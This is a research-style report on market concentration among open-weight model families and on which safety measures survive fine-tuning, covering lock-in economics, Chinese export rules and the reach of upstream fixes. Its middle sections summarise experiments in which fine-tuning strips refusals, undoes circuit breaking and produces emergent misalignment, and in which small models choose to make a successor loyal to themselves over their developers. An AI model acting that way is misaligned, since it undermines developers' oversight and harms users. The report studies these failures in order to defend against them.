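Crowding within families could also limit concentration. If a new fine-tune of a popular model competes with thousands of others for attention, someone who wants an audience has a reason to start from a less popular base. However, Liu measured downloads per model, not the number of new models. Many people make adapters for their own use and don't care whether anyone else downloads them, so families may keep growing long after their average model has stopped attracting many users.

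### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur made the best-known argument that an early lead can become permanent. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that a market can settle on a technology that is not the most efficient, that nobody could have predicted, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies can't easily dislodge. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the assumptions in detail.

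Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Someone who prefers B gets a payoff of a + s·n_A from choosing A and b + s·n_B from choosing B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, s is the benefit that each one adds, and b is larger than a. That person will choose A anyway if

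$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{s}$$

For example, suppose each new adopter is equally likely to prefer base model A or B, and their preferred model is worth 5 points more to them than the other. Each earlier adopter of a model adds 0.1 points to its value through better tools. Once A leads by more than 50 adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, so the lead grows with every arrival. Until either model has such a lead, people choose the model they prefer, and A's lead goes up or down by one at random. One model eventually gets more than 50 ahead, which takes roughly 2,500 arrivals on average. If A is ahead by 25 at some point, it has about a 75 percent chance of winning.

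In Arthur's model the losing family never gets another adopter, whereas in the Pólya urn early luck settles the shares but both families can keep growing.

### Does lock-in apply to base models?

Arthur assumes that adopters keep the technology they choose, but developers who fine-tune models choose again with every project, and switching can be easy. A hobbyist can change the model's name in a training script and run it again on the same graphics card. The old adapter won't work with the new model's weights, so developers have to repeat the training and any tests. For a hospital that has spent months validating a system, those tests may cost much more than the training.

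Easy switching doesn't rule out lock-in, though. Newcomers in Arthur's model have nothing to switch from and still choose the leader, because the accumulated benefits belong to the leader alone. That is mostly not true of base models. Popular training software works with models from many developers, and someone who has learned to train a LoRA adapter on Llama can do it on Qwen. Railways are a contrasting case. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, notes that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when connecting railways use it. A fine-tuned medical chatbot gains little such benefit from sharing a base model with somebody else's legal chatbot, unless their makers want to merge them.

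The benefits would also have to keep growing as adoption grows. Arthur points out that if they level off, two technologies can share the market. The benefits seem likely to level off for base models, since the first good tutorial helps far more than the thousandth. In the example above, a leader with 1,000 adopters has a 100-point advantage over a newcomer with none. If the benefits stop growing after 200 adopters, the advantage is only 20 points, and a newcomer that is 21 points better will win over even people with no natural preference for it.

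Arthur assumes that two technologies start together and no third one appears, but developers have released a notably better open model every few months. He also assumes that nobody owns or promotes the technologies, whereas a company releasing a base model can pay for the missing tools itself and have them ready at launch.

Different needs can keep a market divided even when wide adoption brings strong benefits. Arthur's example is cotton spinning, where two types of machine coexisted into the 1920s. One was more efficient but needed particular grades of cotton, while the other could handle a wider range. The split between Qwen's small models and DeepSeek's very large ones looks similar.

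Lock-in is therefore a poor description of the market so far. It may fit narrower cases better, such as a company whose safety tests, hardware and contracts are all specific to one model.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

"Concentration is inevitable" could mean that some concentration will always arise, that the current leader was bound to lead, or that a leader will keep its lead. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

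Some concentration is nearly certain. Avoiding it would require thousands of organisations to pretrain models worth adapting, or the cost of pretraining to fall close to that of fine-tuning. Even then, differences in quality would make some models more popular than others. But "some concentration" could mean anything from two dozen equal suppliers to a single one. Concentration on Hugging Face fell sharply after 2022 and rose again in 2025 without any change in the basic economics, so its present level is not inevitable.

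Qwen's lead was not inevitable. The Music Lab experiment suggests that when several candidates are good, chance partly determines which one wins. Deliberate decisions mattered at least as much. Alibaba released models in every size class, while Meta released few new ones after Llama 4. We can't say how often Qwen would have won if 2024 were repeated, because we have only one history to study. A mediocre model would probably have had little chance, since the worst songs in Music Lab never became great hits.

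The claim that a leader keeps its lead is the weakest of the three. Two developers have lost the lead since late 2023, and the conditions for lock-in mostly don't hold. Qwen has several advantages, including breadth, tools and a cloud business, and it may well lead for years. But to stay ahead it has to keep releasing good open models, which isn't entirely up to Alibaba.

### If the leading supplier stops

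The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes meetings between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. Two of Reuters's sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

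China's government could stop open-weight releases, as *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued in August, but it also gains from them. Open models spread Chinese technology, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and undercut expensive American products. Webster thought the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could eventually outweigh these benefits and lead the government to restrict releases.

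The draft rules that followed in October were milder than the July report suggested. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. Technology that is already public, including through open-source release, would be exempt. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reported a ministry spokesperson's statement that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), citing an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reported that both companies had registered within a week and could release models openly.

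According to that account, a model counts as large if it used more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for capability. The models that most people fine-tune are far below the compute and parameter limits. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 7.61 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, this comes to about 8 × 10²³ operations, under one percent of the threshold. The rules would still restrict models of any size trained on what China classes as "important data", and ban exports of those trained on "core data", so a broad reading of those categories could affect small models too.

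Even a complete Chinese ban would not remove the weights that people have already downloaded. Developers could keep fine-tuning existing Qwen models for as long as those models remained competitive, and Qwen would lose its share of new derivatives over months or years as other developers' models improved. Governments can cut off access to closed models more easily. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

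A company can also change its policy without any government involved. Alibaba has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to The Next Web.

A rough calculation suggests that losing Chinese suppliers might reduce concentration but leave most new derivatives descended from two companies' models. In February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 70 percent of new derivatives of the models that Lambert and Brand track, Meta's for 11 percent, Google's for about 10 percent and European developers' for 4 percent. The HHI was about 0.50, equivalent to two equal suppliers. If developers who would have used Chinese models switched to the other suppliers in proportion to those suppliers' existing shares, Meta's share would rise to 37 percent and Google's to 33 percent. The HHI would fall to about 0.27, equivalent to just under four equal suppliers.

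## Which safety properties survive fine-tuning?

Safety properties that developers build in during pretraining have generally survived fine-tuning better than the refusals they add in post-training. The evidence comes from a handful of experiments, mostly on small models, and some of the results conflict. No measure in these experiments reliably stopped fine-tuning from creating new faults.

Derivatives clearly inherit abilities. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted the scores of 2,934 public models on six benchmarks. When their method accounted for which models descended from which, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose by up to 7 to 10 percentage points.

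Safety may not survive fine-tuning as reliably as capabilities do, partly because people are less likely to check it. Someone who fine-tunes a model for medical billing will notice if it can no longer write a sentence, but may never test whether it still refuses to help with fraud.

### How to measure retention

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a base model, one with a safety measure and one without, and then fine-tunes both in the same way. Let h be the share of harmful answers before fine-tuning and h′ the share afterwards. Retention is then

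$$R = \frac{h'_{\text{without}} - h'_{\text{with}}}{h_{\text{without}} - h_{\text{with}}}$$

R is 1 if the measure makes as much difference after fine-tuning as it did before, and 0 if the difference disappears. Suppose a measure cuts harmful answers from 60 percent to 5 percent. Fine-tuning then raises the protected model's rate to 30 percent and leaves the unprotected model's at 60 percent. R is 30/55, or about 0.55, so more than half of the benefit remains even though the protected model gives harmful answers six times as often as before.

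Many experiments lack the unprotected version. They show how much worse a model became, but not how much of the original benefit it kept.

### Refusals from post-training

The best-known early results come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had both learned to refuse harmful requests during post-training. Each model received 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

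Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary datasets and repeated the test. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
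| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Fine-tuning on harmless material made the model more harmful in every case, but the models kept some of their refusals, and even the worst one responded harmfully to less than a third of requests.

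The loss of safety also depended on the fine-tuning settings. Llama-2's safety generally deteriorated more with smaller batches of examples and with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more. Extra passes over the data did not always make it worse.

Fine-tuned models consistently complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, so an overall refusal rate can hide a large drop in one category.

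Both of those models date from 2023, but Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar loss in a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves, whose post-training included refusals of harmful requests. After they fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, it complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests. They describe the earlier rate as near zero, but also say that it nearly quadrupled, which implies a starting rate of about 10 percent.

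People who set out to remove a model's refusals can do so far more thoroughly than ordinary fine-tuning does by accident.

### Why refusals fade

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its earlier training as its weights change, or fine-tuning may upset the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Ordinary instruction datasets answer nearly every request, so a model trained on one sees many examples of complying and very few of refusing.

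Refusals may also be shallow. Maini and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model usually goes on to refuse if it begins with an apology and to help if it begins with "Sure". If safety training mostly affects that opening, a small change in the weights could undo it.

A more general theory comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back toward the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller post-training data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ the amounts by which the model's fit to each worsens when it trains on a little new data. Up to a constant factor, Ji and colleagues derive

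$$\frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull. For Qwen2.5, this ratio is about 270 based on the token counts given earlier, so the theory predicts that new training would disturb the post-trained behaviour hundreds of times more than the pretrained behaviour.

This prediction depends on strong assumptions. The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, but real fine-tuning comes last and can have an influence far out of proportion to the amount of data used. The derivation also assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution.

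Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. During the second round of training, the models' scores for the first behaviour fell quickly and then levelled off. Models that had seen more examples of the first behaviour started with higher scores but ended with lower ones. In tests on Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in the larger models. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

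Training on unsafe answers will make a model less safe whether or not it is elastic, so the drop in safety is weak evidence of elasticity. The worse final score after more safety training is harder to explain, and elasticity does account for it. But the experiment does not show whether ordinary fine-tuning, on material unrelated to safety, also moves a model back toward its pretraining.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

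The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Without safety examples, the harmful-answer rate after fine-tuning was 31.8 percent. It fell to 21.8 percent with 250 safety examples, 19.7 percent with 500, and 22.1 percent with 1,000. Using 500 examples reversed 46 percent of the increase that fine-tuning had caused, and adding more didn't help further.

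This remedy also depends on whoever does the fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can add safety examples to every customer's data, but the developer of an open model can only recommend that others do so.

A developer can instead try to make the safeguard itself more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. This method trains a model to scramble its internal processing when it deals with a prohibited subject. It worked well at first, but fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly undid it. A version with additional training against simulated attacks failed in the same way.

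Maini and colleagues tried teaching their model during post-training to associate harmful text with a special warning tag. After the mathematics fine-tuning, it still complied with about 30 percent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 percent for the model without tags. Introducing the tags during pretraining worked much better.

### Knowledge left out of pretraining

A model can't easily provide information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset and others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach facts relevant to biological weapons.

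The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute needed to train the model.

The researchers tested the filtered models on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original benchmark, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear loss.

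Fine-tuning on WikiText did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, so R was close to 1. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models directly on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with post-training safeguards withstood.

That is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but 305 million tokens is about 0.06 percent of the models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a short fine-tuning job could probably run a longer one. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the stand-in datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The result is more reassuring about accidental loss. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on customer-service conversations has almost no chance of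 restoring the missing knowledge, though one that uses a large collection of virology papers might restore some of it.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each abstract with its question. A filtered model with access to a search engine could therefore use facts it had never learned. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using information in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every test.

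O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the subject, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

The experiment had a proper control and tested the models under unusually long further training. However, it covered only one subject and one model size, and none of the models had been post-trained into chat assistants. There is good evidence that filtering can keep a narrow body of knowledge out of a small model's derivatives. It is less certain how well this works for much larger models, which can infer more from the remaining data.

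### Dispositions from pretraining

Many safety properties are behavioural tendencies, such as declining a harmful request or accepting correction. Maini and colleagues varied the pretraining data of their 1.7-billion-parameter models and found that leaving out text about bad behaviour doesn't necessarily produce good behaviour.

Software scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote the mildly and moderately harmful ones to explain the dangers or give context. The worst pages were turned into conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request, and then into educational articles about why such requests were wrong. All the models went through the same kind of post-training and then the mathematics fine-tuning.

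| Pretraining data | Harmful requests obeyed after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 38.8 |
| Only the least harmful pages | 43.8 |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6 |
| With rewritten pages and refusals | 25.1 |
| With rewritten pages, refusals and moral education | 20.0 |

Training only on the safest pages made the final model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think the model was trained on too little harmful material to recognise it. The full set of changes roughly halved the rate of harmful compliance, and this benefit remained after both post-training and fine-tuning.

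Inserting a warning tag throughout harmful passages during pretraining reduced the rate further, to about 8 percent. The model learned to predict the tag wherever text was becoming harmful. Safe Beam Search uses these predictions when generating text. At each step, it considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This method is part of the software that runs the model, so someone who downloads a derivative and runs it with standard software would not get this part of the protection.

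O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on models from Maini and colleagues. The variants with safer pretraining data did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the ordinary ones. Safer pretraining data may therefore benefit people who fine-tune in good faith while offering little protection against attackers.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for knowledge but not for dispositions. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning it. Being rude or going along with a bad request requires no special facts, and a model can learn these tendencies from almost any part of the data.

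Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide a partial exception. They asked whether models behave badly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model:

- one with ordinary data
- one with most discussion of AI removed
- one with extra documents about AI systems choosing harmful actions
- one with extra documents about AI systems choosing good ones

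The extra documents made up about 1 percent of the training data. They included news stories, research papers and science fiction.

The test described a situation and offered two actions. One question asked whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the model trained on more text about bad AI. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31 percent, so filtering did help with a disposition in this case. Adding examples of good AI behavior helped more, lowering the rate to 9 percent.

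Tice and colleagues based the extra documents on situations from the test, which makes the 9 percent figure less impressive. But they also tested the models on 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook, for which they wrote no documents. The rate on those questions fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the models had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

All four models then received the same post-training, on over two million example conversations and then about 260,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With a prompt describing the AI as helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time and the one with good examples 9 percent. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, which would make R about 0.7. This figure is rough because the measurements before and after post-training may not have used the same prompt.

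Bad examples had a less lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about harmful AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did, possibly because post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. However, the harm lasted in some other versions, which were given the bad examples only near the end of training.

Adding good examples late in pretraining also worked. Without the special prompt, a model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2 percent for a model trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. A developer could therefore add this measure to an existing pretrained model instead of starting again. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

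### Did the models drift back?

Tice and colleagues also looked for the drift that Ji and colleagues predicted. They fine-tuned their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of programming examples and general multiple-choice questions. The models stayed at roughly the level they had reached after post-training.

This suggests that dispositions from pretraining can survive fine-tuning, but it complicates the idea that only pretraining has lasting effects, because the ordinary model also kept the improvement it had gained in post-training. In the experiments by Qi and Maini and their colleagues, by contrast, much less fine-tuning was enough to weaken refusals.

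The results may differ because the experiments measured different things. A model could keep its habit of choosing the better of two described actions but lose its habit of refusing to write harmful answers, or the reverse. The fine-tuning data may also matter, since multiple-choice practice keeps a model familiar with the test format, while mathematics problems train it to answer every request in full. The published results can't settle this because the experiments used different models, data and tests.

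Tice and colleagues also used simple tests. GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1 percent of the time with an ordinary helpful prompt and 99 percent of the time when told to imitate a misaligned AI, so a capable model can easily identify the answer the developers want. The small models' scores show what they predict an AI would choose, which may not indicate what a more capable model would do over a long task. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much chance affected the results.

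### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also create faults that the base model never had. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Tice and colleagues tested whether better pretraining would prevent this. They fine-tuned their four models on three sets of conversations in which an assistant gave subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. They then asked the models general questions and had GPT-4o score the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

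All four models became misaligned with all three datasets. One model, trained on the extra stories about good AI and then on risky financial advice, recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Misalignment rates varied, but no model did consistently better than the others. The extra documents had made a large difference that lasted through post-training and 728 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not reliably protect against this misalignment.

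Whether a safety property survives fine-tuning depends on the later training as well as the original safety measure, so a model derived from a safe base model may not be safe. A company might build a medical assistant by fine-tuning a well-behaved base model on a dataset full of bad advice that it hasn't checked, and end up with faults unrelated to medicine. The base model's developer could not find this problem by testing the base model.

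Tice and colleagues point to two better defences that act late in training. In inoculation prompting, the developer explicitly instructs the model to produce the bad behaviour during fine-tuning, so that it learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and is less likely to show it elsewhere. Activation steering adjusts the model's internal signals directly. Both would have to be applied by the maker of the derivative.

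### What travels outside the weights

Some safety measures are in the documents released with a model rather than in its weights. A licence may prohibit certain uses, and a model card may list known risks and test results. These measures survive only if the maker of the derivative passes them on.

Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face and found that the licences differed in 15 percent of pairs. They put the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the changes, and 84 percent of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Licences that restrict use, such as Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences, tended to come before permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0.

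The Gemma licence requires developers to give a copy of the terms to anyone who receives a derivative, and it prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often switched to MIT or Apache 2.0, neither of which contains such rules. The original terms may still apply to a relabelled model, but people who download it may never learn about them.

Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. On average, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card can be adequate, since it may link to the parent's. But an automatically generated card can't show whether a derivative still refuses harmful requests unless somebody has tested it.

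Laufer and colleagues also found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Independent random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so developers must tend to change the same things in the same direction, for instance by listing fewer languages and keeping English. Shared fine-tuning software probably contributes, because it generates similar descriptions for all its users.

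The comparison covered tags, licences and other descriptive information, so it can't show whether siblings also behave alike. The refusal experiments suggest they might, because fine-tuning on several quite different datasets weakened refusals every time. If so, testing a few typical fine-tunes would be a better guide to a family's safety than testing the base model alone.

### The measures compared

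| Measure | Retention | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals from post-training | Partial: harmful answers rose by 11.5 to 26.3 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning in tests by Qi and colleagues | Moderate: Maini and colleagues found a similar loss, but the models were old or small |
| Safety examples mixed into fine-tuning | Undid up to 46 percent of the damage from Alpaca | Weak: one 2023 model |
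| Circuit breaking | Poor: fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it | Moderate: a direct test, but on one size of model |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of pretraining | High: no change after ordinary fine-tuning, and resistance to 305 million tokens on the missing subject | Strong for one subject in small models; no protection against information in the prompt |
| Rewritten pages, refusals and moral education in pretraining | Substantial: 20.0 percent harmful compliance after fine-tuning, against 38.8 percent without | Moderate: a good control, but one small model size and one fine-tuning task |
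| Warning tags in pretraining | High: about 8 percent harmful compliance after fine-tuning | Moderate to weak: as above, and some of the benefit may need special software |
| Examples of good AI behaviour in pretraining | High under ordinary training, but no reliable protection against emergent misalignment | Moderate: Tice and colleagues used a good control but simple two-choice tests |
| Licence terms and documentation | Partial: 15 percent of children had a different licence, and model cards were about half as long | Strong for what the records contain; no evidence about behaviour |

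## How many descendants does an upstream safety measure reach?

Even in the most popular family, a safety measure added to a base model probably reaches only a minority of new derivatives, and it reaches almost none of the existing ones. Let s be the family's share of all derivatives, u the fraction of the family's derivatives that people make from a checkpoint with the measure, and R the retention after fine-tuning. Then

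$$\text{reach} = s \times u \times R$$

Qwen had 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026. If half of them started from an improved checkpoint and retention was one half, the reach would be 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 17 percent. Both halves are assumptions, and the result changes a lot with them:

| Case | s (%) | u (%) | R (%) | Reach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 69 | 50 | 50 | 17 |
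| Every derivative in existence belongs to the family | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning removes nothing | 69 | 50 | 100 | 35 |
| Every Qwen checkpoint has the measure | 69 | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the measure | 69 | 10 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen's share of all recorded derivatives on the hub | 18 | 50 | 50 | 4.5 |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the reach, but a share of 69 percent can't double. The fraction u has the widest range. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is one of Qwen's most popular models, yet its 2,974 fine-tunes are about a tenth of the 28,908 that Hugging Face lists for Qwen. A developer who improves one checkpoint will therefore reach few of its derivatives, however dominant it is. Applying the same measure to every model in a release could multiply the reach by ten.

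Repeated fine-tuning reduces the reach only slightly. If each round halves the benefit, a fine-tune of a fine-tune keeps a quarter of it, but only about 21 percent of the fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues mapped started from another fine-tune. If all of those were in the second generation, average retention would fall from 50 to 45 percent and the reach from 17 to 15 percent.

### Do people adopt the improved version?

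Developers often publish an update under a new name and leave the old model online, so fine-tuners have to notice the update and choose it. The download totals that Lambert and Brand list for May 2026 give a rough idea of how many do.

| Earlier version | Downloads (millions) | Later version | Downloads (millions) | Later version's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.2 | 24 |
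| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 58.7 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.3 | 35 |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 | 5.0 | Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 | 4.9 | 49 |

The earlier versions had a head start of several months, so these shares understate how many people chose the update once it was available. They also measure downloads rather than fine-tunes. Still, at least a year after most people could have switched, none of the four updates had overtaken its predecessor.

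Wei and colleagues' disruption index implies a similar figure. If merges are ignored, a new model typically attracted just under a quarter of the total derivatives that it and its parent gained. Most of those new models came from outsiders, so an official update should attract a larger share. A value of one half for u is therefore plausible for a well-publicised update but optimistic for one with little publicity.

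### Derivatives that skip post-training

A developer can add refusals to an instruction-tuned checkpoint, but models fine-tuned from the pretrained-only version won't inherit them. If a fraction p of a family's derivatives start from pretrained-only checkpoints, u can't exceed 1 − p for any measure the developer applies in post-training.

Nobody appears to have published p for a whole hub. Hugging Face's table separates Qwen's derivatives into adapters, fine-tunes and compressed copies, but not by the kind of parent. Lambert and Brand's download totals are again a rough substitute, because both versions of some models appear in their lists of the ten most-downloaded models in each size class.

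| Model | Pretrained-only (millions) | Instruction-tuned (millions) | Pretrained-only share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 42.3 | 42.0 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.4 | 68.6 | 43 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.4 | 6.1 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.1 | 42.9 | 33 |

This selection favours models whose pretrained-only version was popular. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 133.8 million downloads, while the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B didn't make the list for its size class, where the tenth-ranked model had 30.2 million. The pretrained-only version therefore had less than 19 percent of the pair's downloads. By the same reasoning, the pretrained-only share for Llama-3.1-8B is below 17 percent.

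Shares of fine-tunes are probably higher than these shares of downloads, because many people download an instruction-tuned model just to talk to it, while a pretrained-only model has few uses besides further training and research. For some families, p could well be a third or more.

This doesn't mean that a third of derivatives are dangerous. A spam filter built from a pretrained-only model doesn't need refusals, and some developers do their own safety training. But besides being better retained, pretraining measures also reach derivatives of pretrained-only models. If Qwen filtered dangerous knowledge out of a model's pretraining data, both the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions would lack it, and so would everything people made from either.

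### Copied weights and live dependencies

Software libraries also have a few popular ancestors and thousands of descendants, but a fix to an ancestor can reach its descendants after release. The best-studied example is npm, the public collection of reusable JavaScript packages. A developer normally lists a package in a file rather than copying its code permanently into the program, and the file often accepts a range of versions, such as anything newer than version 2. When someone installs the program, npm downloads a suitable version of the package, along with any packages it needs in turn. If the package's maintainer has fixed a security hole, the next installation can include the fix even if the program's author did nothing.

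Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues mapped the dependencies among 676,539 packages in *Small World with High Risks* (2019). In 2018, between 134,774 and 166,086 other packages depended directly or indirectly on each of the five most influential ones, up to a quarter of the total. A fix to one of these five could in principle spread to all its dependents within days.

A fine-tuned model has no such connection to its parent, because its maker copied the parent's weights, changed them and saved the result as a separate file. If Qwen corrects a fault in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 2,974 existing fine-tunes will keep the fault until their makers retrain them from the corrected model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of whether to release a model's weights, and it includes a cost for open release partly because nobody can recall copies.

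Adapters are a partial exception. Anyone who runs an adapter must also load the parent, so if Qwen replaced the parent's weights under the same name, people who downloaded the parent again would run their adapters on the corrected weights. Adapters make up 70 percent of Qwen's listed derivatives, so this could reach a large part of the family. However, each adapter was trained to work with the old weights, and a change big enough to improve safety might make the adapter worse at its job. Releasing the update under a new name, as DeepSeek and Mistral did, avoids that risk but leaves existing adapters on the old weights.

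Live connections don't guarantee that fixes arrive, either. Many npm developers use a lock file, which records the exact version of every package so that the program behaves the same on every computer. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that such a program won't install a patched version until someone regenerates the file. For much of the period they studied, 30 to 40 percent of packages depended on code with a publicly known fault that nobody had patched. Developers surveyed in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) still named widely used but unmaintained packages as a risk, and complained of so many security alerts that the important ones were hard to spot.

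The connection that delivers fixes can also deliver attacks. In July 2018, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a version of the package eslint-scope that tried to send users' files to a remote server. Copying protects existing fine-tunes from this kind of attack, because nobody can change their weights by tampering with the parent. Permanent copies therefore favour measures built into the base model before release. A developer has one good chance to include them, and later mistakes upstream can't remove them from existing copies.

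### How long a late fix takes

Suppose a family has N derivatives, gains g more each day, and its developer publishes a fix that every newcomer uses but no existing derivative receives. After t days, the fraction of the family with the fix is

$$c(t) = \frac{gt}{N + gt}$$

Qwen had 151,448 derivatives in August 2026, according to figures that Constellation Research quotes. At about 195 new ones a day, the family gains 71,175 in a year, so the fix would then cover 32 percent of 222,623 derivatives. Covering half would take 777 days, a little over two years.

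This is close to a best case for the uptake of a fix. If only half of the newcomers started from the corrected checkpoint and retention was one half, the fix's total effect after a year would be equivalent to its full effect on 8 percent of the family.

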